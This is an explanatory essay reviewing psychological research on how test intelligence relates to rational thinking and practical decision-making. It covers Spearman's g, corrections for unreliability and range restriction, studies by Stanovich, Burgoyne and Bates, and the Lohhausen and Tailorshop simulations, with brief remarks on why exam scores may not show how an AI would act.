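# Test Intelligence and Real-World Decision-Making: What Human Data Show and What Follows for Judging AI

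## What the question means and how a correlation can answer it

Across large groups, people who do well on tests also tend to make good decisions. There are exceptions, since some people who excel at exams and mathematics make poor decisions about money, work and other people, and some with weak exam results run businesses and households well. Since the early twentieth century, psychologists have studied how strong the link is and what causes it. The answer also matters for artificial intelligence (AI), because people often treat an AI system's exam scores as a sign of how well it would act.

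Test intelligence is what IQ tests, school exams and mathematics tests measure in common. Practical decision-making means choosing and carrying out actions that serve one's goals, in situations that nobody has set up as a test. People doubted that test intelligence was a guide to practical decision-making before IQ tests existed. *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), by the English psychologist Charles Spearman, discusses the complaint that "high marks in Greek syntax are no test" of a man's capacity to command troops. Spearman, who had been an army officer in India before he became a psychologist (Revelle, 2014, *Charles Spearman*), thought the complaint useless without measurement. He wanted researchers to find out how accurately exams measure general intelligence, and then how much general intelligence matters for a given post alongside force of will, honesty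 and zeal.

### What tests have in common

A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together. When r is 1, a person's score on one measure exactly determines their score on the other. When r is 0, people who score high on one do no better on the other, on average, than anyone else. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, someone who is above average on one measure has a 60% chance of being above average on the other when r is 0.3, a 67% chance when r is 0.5 and an 80% chance when r is 0.8.

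The square of r is the share of variance that the two measures have in common. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average. A correlation of 0.3 means 9% shared variance, which sounds negligible, but it also means that if one person scores higher than another on one measure, the chance that they score higher on the other is about three in five instead of even. Neither figure shows what causes the relationship.

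Spearman gathered exam results from boys at an English preparatory school and adjusted their ranks for age. He added a test of how well they could tell musical pitches apart and a ranking of their musical talent. The exam subject "English" covers the lessons the school taught in English, such as history and geography.

| | Mathematics | English | French | Classics | Music |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
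| English | 0.64 | | | | |
| French | 0.67 | 0.67 | | | |
| Classics | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.83 | | |
| Music | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.63 | |
| Pitch | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive. Boys who were good at Latin and Greek tended to be good at mathematics too, and even at hearing which of two notes was higher. Spearman concluded that all these activities draw, in different degrees, on one common function. Psychologists now call this pattern the general factor, or g, the statistical factor that captures the tendency of people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Later psychologists, including Thomson and Thurstone, objected that tests fall into groups, each with its own ability. According to Revelle, g has since revived in hierarchical models, in which the group abilities correlate with one another and g is a higher-level factor above them. Because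 g is a summary of correlations, it doesn't show what in the brain or in upbringing causes them.

Researchers also distinguish fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, from crystallised intelligence, the knowledge and skill a person has built up. The difference matters for decisions because fluid intelligence tends to decline with age while experience accumulates.

Scores on college admission tests correlate strongly with g. In *Scholastic Assessment or g?*, Frey and Detterman (2004) studied 917 people from a large American survey who had taken both the SAT, the best-known American admission test, and a battery of ten military aptitude tests. They extracted g from the military battery and found that it correlated 0.82 with SAT scores, meaning the two shared 67% of their variance. In *What We Know, Are Still Getting Wrong, and Have Yet to Learn*, Frey (2019) reports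 that other studies found correlations from roughly 0.5 to 0.9, depending on the sample and the definition of intelligence.

The results for school exams are similar. *Intelligence and educational achievement* (Deary, Strand and colleagues, 2007) followed more than 70,000 English children from an intelligence test at 11 to national exams at 16. It compared two latent variables, which researchers can't measure directly but estimate from what several tests have in common. General intelligence at 11 correlated 0.81 with general exam achievement at 16. It accounted for 58.6% of the variance in mathematics, 48% in English and 18.1% in art and design.

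Mathematics is therefore a good stand-in for test intelligence, but g did not explain around two fifths of the variance in those mathematics results. Girls in the same study did better in the exams without any advantage in g. Course grades correlate less strongly with g than standardised test scores do. *Does Students' Level of Intelligence Moderate the Relationship Between Socio-Economic Status* (2024) gives correlations of 0.61 to 0.77 for test scores and about 0.44 for grades. Diligence probably explains part of the remaining variance, and this complicates any link between exam results and later decisions. A diligent person may both pass exams and pay bills on time, and g may be only part of the reason.

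### What counts as a good decision

One standard for judging decisions is whether they follow the principles of rational choice. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff (2020) define competence this way in *Decision-Making Competence*. The rationality tests that psychologists have built on such principles are convenient because a researcher can score them without knowing what the person wants. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has made a mistake, whatever their taste in drinks.

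Gigerenzer (2024), in *The rationality wars*, objects that these principles apply only narrowly. Leonard Savage, who gave the theory of rational choice one of its standard formulations, thought it a proper guide only in "small worlds", where one knows every possible future state and every consequence of one's actions. For decisions outside small worlds, such as whether to launch a new product, Gigerenzer would judge a way of deciding by how well it works in its environment. He retells a story from the philosopher John Searle, who tried during the Vietnam War to argue a Pentagon official out of the bombing of North Vietnam. The official, who had a doctorate in mathematical economics, drew two curves on a blackboard and explained that the enemy would have to give up where they intersected. North Vietnam fought on until the American forces left in 1973. The story only illustrates how an argument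 can follow correctly from its model and still be useless in practice, since Searle opposed the policy and Gigerenzer calls himself a combatant in the dispute over rationality.

Another standard is whether the decision served the person's own goals. This is closest to what people usually mean by deciding well, but it is the hardest standard to apply. A physicist who turns down a better-paid job at a bank to stay in research has decided badly only if she wanted the money. Researchers seldom know what each person wanted, so they often use outcomes that nearly everyone wants, such as staying solvent, healthy and employed.

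Results depend on luck as well as judgement. A bet that wins $200 with a probability of 60% and otherwise loses $100 gains $80 on average, so accepting it is a good decision for anyone who can afford the loss. That person will still lose four times in ten, and whoever made the bad decision to take the other side will then win. The result of one round is therefore weak evidence of who chose wisely, but after a hundred rounds the person who accepted the good bet will almost certainly be in profit.

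People make many of life's large decisions, such as choosing a career or a spouse, a few times at most, and how well a choice turns out can depend on family money as well as on how sensible it was. To measure the quality of decisions, a researcher must therefore collect many of them per person or judge each by what the person could have known at the time.

### Three meanings of "separable"

When people say that test intelligence and practical decision-making are separable, they may have any of three claims in mind.

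The weakest claim is that the correlation (r) is below 1, so some people rank higher on one ability than on the other. Hardly anyone disputes this. Spearman noted that the best musician in his preparatory school was "far from standing high intellectually", but saw no conflict with his theory. He wrote of correlation that "so far from excluding deviations, it proclaims them and even estimates their exact probability".

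In a dissociation, a person has one ability intact while the other is badly impaired or absent. This is a stronger finding than an imperfect correlation, which does not imply that such people exist. Height and weight correlate imperfectly among adults, and many tall people weigh less than shorter ones, but nobody has height without weight. Similarly, r could fall short of 1 even if every able mathematician made at least tolerably good decisions, with some deciding only a little better than others.

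The strongest claim is that some process of growth, teaching or engineering could produce one ability without the other. This doesn't follow from either of the weaker claims. Suppose an injury ruins a man's decision-making but leaves his IQ unchanged. He acquired both abilities before the injury, and he may have needed sound everyday judgement as a child to learn what the IQ test measures. His case shows that an adult can lose one ability and keep the other, but it leaves open whether the ability the test measures could have been produced without good judgement.

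A strong correlation among people also doesn't show that a machine with one ability will have another. People who are good at arithmetic tend to be good at many other mental tasks, but a pocket calculator can do only arithmetic. Human correlations describe people who have similar brains and who all grew up both taking lessons and handling daily life. Even a correlation of 1 among them need not hold for a machine that acquired its abilities differently. For this reason, an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, calls it faulty reasoning to conclude from ChatGPT's exam passes that the system is as competent as a student who passes.

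### Correcting for unreliable measures

A low correlation between two tests can mean that the abilities have little to do with each other, or only that the tests measure them badly. Spearman worked out how to tell these apart. He treated each observed score as a true score plus error, and error scatters people at random, which hides whatever connection the true scores have. The reliability of a measure is how far it gives consistent results. Researchers can estimate it by testing the same people twice with equivalent tests and correlating the two sets of scores. The correction is then

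corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of one measure × reliability of the other)

Suppose an IQ test with a reliability of 0.9 correlates 0.30 with a decision-making test with a reliability of 0.5. To correct for measurement error, we divide 0.30 by the square root of the product of the reliabilities (√0.45, or about 0.67). This gives a correlation of about 0.45 and raises the shared variance from 9% to 20%.

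Spearman checked the formula with a rifle target. He had a man and a woman shoot at the same series of numbered bands and wrote down the numbers they hit. The man's hits correlated 0.52 with the woman's. The man's separate rounds correlated 0.74 with each other and the woman's 0.36, so the corrected figure was 0.52 ÷ √(0.74 × 0.36), or 1.00, which was correct because both had aimed at the same numbers and only their marksmanship differed.

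Luck makes a person's outcomes a less reliable measure of their decisions, which lowers the observed correlation with intelligence. Suppose intelligence correlates 0.6 with the true quality of people's decisions, and a researcher has a perfect intelligence test but only one financial outcome per person, with a reliability of 0.1. The observed correlation will be about 0.19. A weak link measured more reliably could produce the same figure, so it is hard to interpret without an estimate of the reliability.

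The correction can mislead. When Spearman applied it to general intelligence and general keenness of the senses, he got correlations of 1.01 in one school and 1.04 in another. No correlation can exceed 1, so results like these are a sign that the estimates going into the formula are rough. Schumacker's *Disattenuating Correlation Coefficients* also reports the psychologist Paul Muchinsky's cautions that a corrected correlation is not directly comparable with an uncorrected one, and that the correction does not change how well the actual test predicts. An employer choosing between applicants on their test scores should therefore look at the raw correlation and use the corrected one only for questions about the abilities themselves.

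The formula also removes only random error, which is a problem for Spearman's own attempt to measure practical sense. He asked the oldest child in a Berkshire village school to rank her schoolmates for "sharpness and common sense out of school". The second-oldest, who had not heard the question beforehand, then made a separate list, and the teachers ranked the children for cleverness in class. The study relied on these opinions and did not observe the children's decisions. Among the 24 children, common sense and school cleverness correlated 0.55, and a footnote gives 0.84, apparently after correction. Spearman treated the two as nearly the same thing. But judges may assume that a child known to be clever also has good sense, and if they all make that mistake, the formula can't remove it. Spearman worried that his judges shared the same prejudices, though he decided that the effect was small.

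### Who is in the sample

Range restriction is a change, usually a fall, in a correlation when a study includes only people already selected on one of the measures. For example, a chart could show every eighteen-year-old in a country as a dot, with test scores running from left to right and quality of decisions from bottom to top. If the two go together, the dots form a long oval that leans up to the right. If a university admits only high scorers, its students are the dots at the right-hand end, which form a short, roundish blob with hardly any lean. A researcher who studies only these students will report a weak correlation, although the link between the two abilities has not changed.

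Frey and Detterman met it in their own data. In a second study they gave 104 students at a private university a test of fluid reasoning, Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, and found a correlation with SAT scores of only 0.483. The students averaged 1372 on the SAT, against 854 in the national sample, and their scores had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 119 against 226. With u for the ratio of the wider spread to the narrower, here 1.90, the usual correction is

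corrected r = ru ÷ √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

which gives 0.72, the figure that Frey and Detterman report. The formula assumes that the oval leans and scatters in the same way along its whole length, including the part that nobody in the study could see. Some of the remaining gap between 0.72 and the earlier 0.82 may come from the tests, since the military battery leans towards crystallised knowledge and Raven's towards fluid reasoning.

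Selection can also raise a correlation, as when a study recruits only very high and very low scorers. Frey and Detterman suspect that this inflated an earlier correlation of 0.81 between the SAT and another test of fluid reasoning.

Selection can also create a correlation between two unrelated measures. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (2017) gives an example with 1,000 applicants whose scores on two measures are unrelated. When the 20% with the highest total are admitted, the correlation among them is -0.71, because an applicant who was weak on one measure could get in only by being strong on the other. Similarly, if a university chose students on exam marks and evidence of good sense combined, its lecturers could find that the most brilliant students tended to be the least sensible, even if the two traits were unrelated among applicants.

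## Tests of rational thinking compared with intelligence tests

Many psychologists study decision-making with rationality tests because luck and family money make real decisions hard to score. Researchers score the answers against the rules of logic, probability or consistent choice, and the problems often have an intuitive answer that is wrong. They can give the same people a rationality test and an IQ test to study whether the two measure the same ability.

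### What people can do and what they tend to do

The psychologist Keith Stanovich argues that IQ tests do not measure rationality. Project Syndicate's *Rationality versus Intelligence* defines rationality as adopting appropriate goals, taking the right action given one's goals and beliefs, and holding beliefs that fit the evidence. In *How to Think Rationally about World Problems* (2018), Stanovich describes people who ruin their retirement because they never thought through the foreseeable results of earlier choices, and otherwise intelligent prosecutors who pursue innocent people because of a theory they formed too early. He calls irrational thinking in people of adequate intelligence "dysrationalia".

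Stanovich's explanation divides deliberate thinking into two parts, which *"Dysrationalia" Among University Students* calls the algorithmic mind and the reflective mind. Roughly, the algorithmic mind carries out the steps of reasoning, and the reflective mind governs whether a person starts reasoning at all or settles for the first idea. Another psychologist, Jonathan Evans, described the same split as the difference between what people are able to do and what they are inclined to do. Stanovich thinks IQ tests mainly measure what people are able to do, because anyone taking one already knows they are supposed to think hard.

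The usual example is a problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of such questions that Shane Frederick published in 2005. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. If the ball costs b, the bat costs b + 1.00, so 2b + 1.00 = 1.10 and the ball costs 5 cents. Most adults can do this sum, so a wrong answer suggests that the person did not stop to check.

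A right answer to a reasoning problem may not show that a person is inclined to reflect. A 2018 experiment by Valerie Thompson and colleagues found that people with higher intelligence scores more often got such problems right with their first, intuitive answer. Practice may have made the correct method automatic for them, so they had no wrong idea to resist.

Some problems also require knowledge that people can't get just by thinking longer. Suppose 85% of a city's cabs are Blue and 15% are Green. A cab hits someone at night and drives off, and a witness says it was Green. In tests, the witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Green? Of every 100 cabs, 15 are Green, and the witness would call 12 of them Green. The other 85 are Blue, and the witness would wrongly call 17 of them Green. So 12 of the 29 cabs the witness calls Green are Green,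 which makes the probability 41%. People who answer 80% have neglected the base rate, the share of Green cabs in the city. Someone who has never learned to combine the base rate with the witness's accuracy may still answer 80% after thinking for ten minutes.

### One latent variable or two

Burgoyne, Mashburn and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, compared the two kinds of test in 331 people aged 18 to 35 from the Georgia Institute of Technology and the city of Atlanta. About half had been to college, so the sample was less selected than the usual student sample. Participants took ten tests of cognitive ability. Three, including Raven's matrices, measured fluid intelligence, three measured working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while doing something else), and four measured attention control. In one attention test,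 an asterisk flashed on one side of the screen, and participants had to look to the other side quickly enough to see a letter there.

They also did four rationality tasks:

- In the conjunction task, participants read about Linda, who was deeply concerned with social justice as a student, and decided whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the first must be at least as likely. Only 25% chose it.
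- In the stereotype task, Jack was drawn at random from a group of 5 engineers and 995 lawyers. He likes science fiction and writes computer programs. The answer marked as correct was that he is probably a lawyer, and 24% gave it.
- In the card task, participants saw cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and had to choose the two that would test the rule that every A has an even number on its back. The answer is A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule, while nothing behind the 4 could. Only 5% got it right.
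- The diagnostic task consisted of problems like the one about the cabs, scored by how far each estimate was from the correct percentage.

Burgoyne and colleagues estimated one latent variable for general intelligence from the ten ability tests and another for rationality from the first three rationality tasks. The two correlated at 0.54, so they shared 29% of their variance. The researchers then tested whether the two were the same by fixing their correlation at 1. This made the model fit the data much worse, by an amount that chance alone would produce in fewer than one in a thousand studies.

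They also asked whether the rationality tasks had anything in common besides general intelligence. They built a model in which one general factor influenced all thirteen tests and a second factor captured anything else the three rationality tasks shared. All three tasks correlated more strongly with the second factor than with the general one: 0.73 against 0.45 for the conjunction task, 0.48 against 0.31 for the stereotype task, and 0.27 against 0.20 for the card task. In *Rational thinking as a general cognitive ability*, Grimm and Richter (2024) also found support for a general rational-thinking factor, using four tests of bias in 299 people.

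These results support the view that intelligence and rationality are separable in the weak sense that they correlate imperfectly. They don't show that anyone has high intelligence and no rationality. They also come from rather poor measures, since the reliabilities of the four rationality tasks ranged from 0.44 to 0.69, compared with 0.72 to 0.91 for the ability tests. The table shows how much correcting for unreliability changes the raw correlations that Burgoyne and colleagues report between each task and Raven's matrices, which had a reliability of 0.81.

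| Task | Reliability | Correlation with Raven's | Corrected correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | 0.69 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Stereotype | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Cards | 0.66 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Diagnostic | 0.44 | −0.32 | −0.54 |

For the stereotype task, correcting for measurement error raises the correlation with intelligence from 0.33 to 0.54 (0.33 ÷ √(0.81 × 0.46)). Much of the weakness of the raw correlation comes from measurement error in the task.

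The diagnostic task is a bigger problem because participants who did better on the other tests gave estimates further from the correct answer. Stanovich and his colleague Richard West found the same pattern in 1998. Burgoyne and colleagues left the task out of their latent variable because including it would have made the variable hard to interpret. They acknowledge that the result could count as evidence against a single underlying ability, since people who were more rational on the other three tasks were less rational on this one.

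The task may be badly made. In one problem, a casino's cameras recognise 99% of known card counters, who are 0.1% of the visitors. Participants must estimate the probability that someone who sets off the alarm is a card counter. The official answer of 9% is correct only if the alarm also goes off for 1% of innocent visitors, but the problem doesn't include that figure. A participant who noticed the omission could not have worked out the expected answer.

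Some answers in the stereotype task are debatable too. In one problem, Kurt works on Wall Street, wears Armani suits and comes from a group in which 3 people live in a condo and 997 in a farmhouse. The official answer is that he lives in a farmhouse. But Burgoyne and colleagues concede that the odds are close to even if his description is 300 times as likely for a condo dweller as for a farmhouse dweller. Some participants marked as irrational may have reasoned well from a different estimate of that ratio.

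The rationality factor is also narrow. It accounts for 74% of the variance in the conjunction task but only 11% in the card task, where scores were so low (0.74 out of 10 on average) that they could hardly distinguish one person from another. In both the conjunction and stereotype tasks, people read a misleading description and then choose between two statements. The factor may therefore partly reflect skill with this kind of question.

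The study suggests that attention control is one reason why rationality and intelligence go together. Fluid intelligence correlated 0.56 with rationality, and the correlation fell to 0.32 once the researchers allowed for attention control. People who can stop themselves from looking at a flashing asterisk may also find it easier to set aside a tempting answer. However, attention control and fluid intelligence at first correlated 0.93, and the researchers had to remove one attention test before they could distinguish the two.

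### The argument that rationality tests are intelligence tests

Timothy Bates, a psychologist at the University of Edinburgh, drew the opposite conclusion from a twin study in the journal Intelligence. He analysed data on 1,570 Australian twins who had taken the Cognitive Reflection Test along with tests of vocabulary, numerical reasoning and pattern-finding (Dolan, 2025, *Twin study suggests rationality and intelligence share the same genetic roots*).

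Bates compared three models in *Cognitive rationality is heritable and lies under general cognitive ability*, as described in a post of the same title on the RIOT IQ forum, a discussion site about intelligence testing. In the first model, rationality and intelligence are unrelated abilities. In the second, they overlap, but the rationality test also measures a separate skill. In the third, rationality is wholly part of general ability, as vocabulary is. The third model fitted best, and adding a separate rationality factor did not improve the fit. Bates rejects the idea that IQ tests overlook irrationality, and told Dolan that the rationality test is "one of the best IQ tests available".

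Bates used data from twins to estimate the influence of genes. Identical twins share nearly all their genes and fraternal twins about half, so a trait is probably heritable if identical twins are much more alike in it than fraternal twins. Bates found that both rationality and intelligence were strongly heritable and that much of their overlap was genetic. This makes a common cause more likely, but it does not show that the two are one ability, because training could still change one more than the other even if the same genes affect both. Stanovich told the John Templeton Foundation that some rational dispositions might resemble heritable personality traits, while other components of rationality might be trainable.

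Bates's test of rationality was also short. The original Cognitive Reflection Test has three questions, and Dolan notes that the study used only a few. In the forum thread *Study suggests that "rationality" can be used to measure one's cognitive ability*, a reader of the paper gives the correlation between the test and the general factor as 0.70. If this second-hand figure is right, general ability accounts for 49% of the variance in the test scores. The rest could be measurement error or something real that IQ tests don't measure. *Cognitive Reflection Enhances Rationality Without Changing the Underlying Cognitive Processes* (2026) reports that a seven-question version had a reliability of 0.70 and correlated 0.62 with intelligence. If Bates's test were equally reliable, 30% of its variance would be error and 21% would remain unexplained. A shorter test would probably have more error and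 less unexplained variance.

Both studies can therefore be sound even though they disagree. A factor is what several tests have in common, so a study with one short rationality test gives little basis for identifying a separate rationality factor. Burgoyne and colleagues used three tasks and found such a factor, though the similar format of two of the tasks may have helped. The tests also differed in content. The bat-and-ball problem is arithmetic, and Bates's intelligence battery included numerical reasoning, whereas the Linda problem and the cards need no calculation. Thomson and Oppenheimer (2016), in *Investigating an alternate form of the cognitive reflection test*, warn that a low score on the Cognitive Reflection Test may reflect weak arithmetic instead of a failure to reflect. Bates has good evidence that this one test mostly measures general ability, but his result can't be extended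 to every kind of rational thinking.

Meyer, Attali and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive reflection is a distinct and measurable trait*, tried to separate reflection from arithmetic. Their study was an adversarial collaboration, designed jointly by researchers who disagreed. They compared an eight-question reflection test with eight mathematics questions of similar difficulty that had no tempting wrong answer. The reflection test better predicted a wide range of beliefs, preferences and judgements. Meyer and colleagues attribute this advantage to reflection itself, which they could also measure with questions that involve no mathematics. This is good evidence that the tempting wrong answers add something to a mathematics test, but weaker evidence against Bates, because mathematical aptitude is only one part of general ability.

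Stanovich's own results also suggest that IQ tests miss less of rationality than his claim and his examples of intelligent people acting foolishly imply. He and his colleagues built the Comprehensive Assessment of Rational Thinking, which has 20 subtests, and its scores correlated 0.695 with a short test of antonyms, word knowledge and analogies. In a 2008 study by West and Stanovich's group, a measure of people's thinking dispositions accounted for only 3% of the variance in rationality beyond what SAT scores explained. Thinking dispositions may matter more than this figure implies if such measures capture them poorly.

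The test's links to life outside the laboratory are modest. Fossen, Neyse and Schröder (2025), in *Does Cognitive Reflection Relate to Preferences and Socio-Economic Outcomes?*, used survey data and fixed their analysis plan in advance. People with higher reflection scores saved more and trusted others more. The evidence for a link with earnings from work was only suggestive, and the other associations they tested were not statistically significant.

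### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias, the tendency to judge claims and evidence in favour of what one already thinks, seems to have little to do with intelligence. For example, a smoker might find more faults than a non-smoker in the same report on passive smoking. Stanovich and West reported in 2007 that people with higher cognitive ability showed this bias about as much as others did. Burgoyne and colleagues cite it as an exception to the usual pattern that more able people do better on rationality tests.

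Differences in what the tasks demand may explain the exception. In the bat-and-ball problem, a clever person who checks the sum will see the mistake and has no reason to defend it. But a smoker who looks for flaws in an unwelcome report about smoking will probably find some, and a clever smoker may find more. Most IQ tests give people no chance to show this bias, because nobody has a stake in which shape completes a pattern. If the finding holds, it strongly supports Stanovich, but a near-zero correlation means only that test scores would not help to tell whether an able person is very biased or hardly biased at all.

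### Choices that contradict each other

Economists can measure rationality without trick questions by checking whether a person's choices could all come from one stable set of preferences, whatever those preferences are.

Suppose that on Monday apples cost £1 and oranges £2, and a shopper with £10 buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. She could have had 4 apples and 2 oranges for £8, so she seems to prefer the basket with more oranges. On Friday the prices have swapped, and she spends £10 on 4 apples and 2 oranges, even though Monday's basket would now cost only £8. Her two choices contradict each other, unless her tastes changed during the week. The generalized axiom of revealed preference rules out such contradictions, as well as longer circles like the earlier one of tea, coffee and water.

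A consistency index measures how serious the contradictions are. It is the largest share of each budget that we can count without producing a contradiction, so a fully consistent person scores 1. If we count only £8 of the shopper's £10, she could not have afforded the other basket with money to spare in either choice, and the contradiction disappears. Her index is therefore 0.8, which economists interpret as wasting up to 20% of her money.

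Syngjoo Choi and colleagues used a computer task to measure how consistent people's choices were in a large panel of Dutch households. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), they reported that people whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth, even after accounting for a range of other differences. This may be because consistent people waste less money, or because wealthier people have had more practice with financial choices.

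Moghaddasi Kelishomi, Sgroi and Sofianos (2026), in *Rationality and Cooperation*, used a similar task to compare consistency with intelligence. Participants first answered 12 questions from Raven's matrices. They then made 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, with equal odds for each. The price of points in each account changed each round. Someone who always put everything into the same account would pass the ordinary consistency test, despite often buying the more expensive points when cheaper ones were just as likely to pay out. The researchers therefore used a stricter index that counts this as a mistake. Scores on this index correlated only mildly with intelligence.

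Participants then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with others from the same quarter of the consistency ranking. In each round, two players chose separately whether to cooperate or defect. They earned 48 points each if both cooperated and 25 each if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 50 and the other 12. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gains 2 points in that round, but earns 23 fewer in every later round if both players defect from then on.

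The most consistent players cooperated substantially more and earned more. To find out why, Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues estimated how often players made two kinds of error. For example, a player might plan to cooperate until her partner defects and to defect from then on. If she defects while her partner is still cooperating, she has made an action error, a slip in carrying out her plan. If she keeps cooperating after her partner defects, she has made a transition error, a failure to update her plan. More consistent players made fewer action errors. Higher intelligence also raised cooperation and earnings, but mainly by reducing transition errors.

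This finding is more informative than another imperfect correlation because it suggests that the two traits help with different parts of a decision. It does not show that some process could produce one ability without the other, which is the strongest sense of separability. The researchers sorted people by their existing consistency, so a third trait, such as conscientiousness, might explain both their consistent choices and their few errors in the game. They also inferred the errors from a statistical model of players' strategies, because nobody can observe what a player meant to do.

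Other experiments support the idea that many inconsistent choices are slips. Moghaddasi Kelishomi and colleagues cite work by Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, whose participants often broke rules of choice they had said they wanted to follow. When they reconsidered their inconsistencies, they changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases and gave up the rule in only 13%. In *Relating Cognitive Skills and Personality Traits to Economic Preferences*, Chavez Padilla, Feng and colleagues (2026) similarly found that psychological traits had little direct effect on what people preferred but strongly affected how noisy their choices were and how often they guessed.

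### Why a rationality test is still a test

In all these tasks, someone else has already noticed that there is a decision to make, gathered the relevant facts and removed the rest. In ordinary life, people have to do this themselves. Someone who could correctly calculate whether their savings will cover retirement may still run short because they didn't think to check at 40.

Scores also depend on how the tester words a problem. Burgoyne and colleagues report that Stanovich and West raised accuracy on one version of the card task by 50% when they kept the logic the same but asked people to imagine being a police officer checking for under-age drinkers in a bar. Familiarity with the questions is another problem. Thomson and Oppenheimer found that many people in the groups researchers usually recruit had already seen those on the Cognitive Reflection Test.

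The largest omission from these tests is the choice of goals. Stanovich's idea of rationality includes adopting appropriate goals, but the bat-and-ball problem and the card task both supply the goal. The budget task lets people choose their own, but it accepts almost any taste for risk, wise or foolish, as long as they apply it consistently. Low scores on related tests of decision-making competence are associated with problems such as bankruptcy, so the tests do measure something that matters outside the laboratory. But the link between test intelligence and practical decision-making could be weaker or stronger than the correlation of 0.54 between a rationality test and an intelligence test.

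## Experiments on finding causes and controlling a system

Most practical decisions require people to work out what would change if they acted. A correlation can be good enough to predict something and still be useless for deciding what to do about it.

Suppose a café owner puts out her awning on sunny days only, which are half of all days, and sells 60 cold drinks on those days and 30 on the others. A supplier could predict the day's sales well by looking at the awning. But these figures don't show whether she would sell more by putting it out every day, because the heat may be what makes people thirsty. To find out, she tosses a coin every morning for two months and puts out the awning if it lands heads, whatever the weather. Days with and without the awning now have about the same mix of sun and cloud. If she sells an average of about 45 drinks a day either way, the awning makes no difference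 to sales.

People can sometimes learn causes from records alone. Suppose 20% of plants flower without a fertiliser and 60% flower with it, and the two groups are otherwise alike. The difference is 40 percentage points, but 20% of the plants would have flowered anyway, so the fertiliser could show its effect only in the other 80%. It made half of those flower (0.40 ÷ 0.80). Psychologists call this proportion the causal power and use it as one standard for judging how well people estimate the strength of a cause.

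Few researchers have directly compared this kind of learning with intelligence. *Individual differences in strategy use and performance during fault diagnosis* describes preliminary results from one such comparison. Participants saw how often a possible cause and an effect occurred together, then judged how likely the two were to be causally linked and how strong the link was. Relatively few gave the answers the theory prescribes, and those who did tended to have higher fluid intelligence. Dündar-Coecke (2022), in *To What Extent Is General Intelligence Relevant to Causal Reasoning?*, gave three intelligence tests to 138 children aged 5 to 11 and interviewed them about sinking, absorption and dissolving. The children's understanding of the three developed unevenly, which suggests that causal reasoning in children depends partly on the subject matter. She also notes that little experimental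 work exists. There is much more evidence from experiments in which people learn how a simulated system works and then try to control it.

### Ten years as mayor

The German psychologist Dietrich Dörner and his colleagues asked students to run Lohhausen, a small town simulated on a computer. Each student served as mayor for ten simulated years, which took ten hours (Dörner and Funke, 2017, *Complex Problem Solving*). The town had more than 2,000 variables. As in a real town, many of them affected one another, the mayor could not see all of them, and some changed even if the mayor did nothing. The goals could also conflict, and nobody had defined exactly what a well-run town was.

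According to Dörner and Funke, people who face complex systems tend to fail in recognisable ways. They reflect less, act faster, take more risks and break more rules. They settle on sweeping explanations and test them less. They also jump from topic to topic and react to the latest figures. For example, a mayor might cut taxes to attract employers, see no new jobs after a month and raise taxes again before any employer has had time to move.

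Dörner's group reported that IQ did not predict who did well in Lohhausen. Students did better if they could stay calm and switch easily between analysing details and looking at the whole. Early researchers used the term "test intelligence" derisively, and Dörner proposed a separate ability, operative intelligence. Running a simulated town is much more like real decision-making than the Linda problem is, so the result, if it held, would be strong evidence that IQ tests miss most of what people need for practical decisions.

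*Impact of Cognitive Abilities and Prior Knowledge on Complex Problem Solving Performance* (Süß and Kretzschmar, 2018) gives several reasons to doubt such early findings. Researchers often scored a single run of a simulation, which is like judging someone's mathematical ability by one question. The goals were also vague, so a participant might pursue something the researchers did not score. For example, a participant playing a mayor who borrowed heavily to build a hospital may have achieved what she wanted and still have received a low score for the town's finances.

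Scoring people on a single run probably isn't enough to explain correlations near zero. In a later simulation of a shirt factory, scores from two runs correlated 0.67. With that reliability and a perfectly reliable intelligence test, a true correlation of 0.5 would still appear as about 0.41. If the true link was that strong, the early scores must have been much less reliable or the mismatch of goals must have mattered a great deal, though small samples could also have hidden the link. Clearer goals make scoring fairer, but as Süß and Kretzschmar acknowledge, people seldom face a single, well-defined goal in real life.

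### Running a shirt factory twice

The factory simulation, called Tailorshop, has fewer variables than Lohhausen and a clear measure of success. Süß ran a version of it in 1990 with 137 students from Berlin high schools, most of them about 17 or 18. The factory had 27 variables, and the students could set ten of them directly. They made decisions for twelve simulated months and saw the results after each month. Each student ran the factory twice from different starting conditions, and the researchers combined the student's two rankings on final assets. The students also took a broad intelligence test, an economics test and a test of how the simulated factory worked.

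| Measure taken before the two runs | Correlation with success |
|---|---|
| Speed on simple mental tasks | 0.08 |
| Memory | −0.03 |
| Creativity | 0.22 |
| Reasoning | 0.34 |
| All four abilities combined | 0.22 |
| General knowledge of economics | 0.36 |
| Knowledge of this factory | 0.51 |

Reasoning predicted success better than the overall intelligence score did, because the overall score also included speed and memory, which hardly mattered. Süß and Kretzschmar think some early studies found little connection between intelligence and success because they used such an overall score.

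Knowledge of the factory predicted success best. The knowledge test included questions on whether workers' motivation depended on their wages and which of six sets of decisions would best achieve a given aim. Students who reasoned well knew more about the factory before the runs began. Once the researchers accounted for knowledge of the factory and of general economics, reasoning had little further effect. The more intelligent students therefore seem to have done better mainly because they better understood what caused what. However, the knowledge test resembled the task itself. All the students had also explored the factory a year earlier, and anyone who worked out how to run it then would have done well on both the test and the task.

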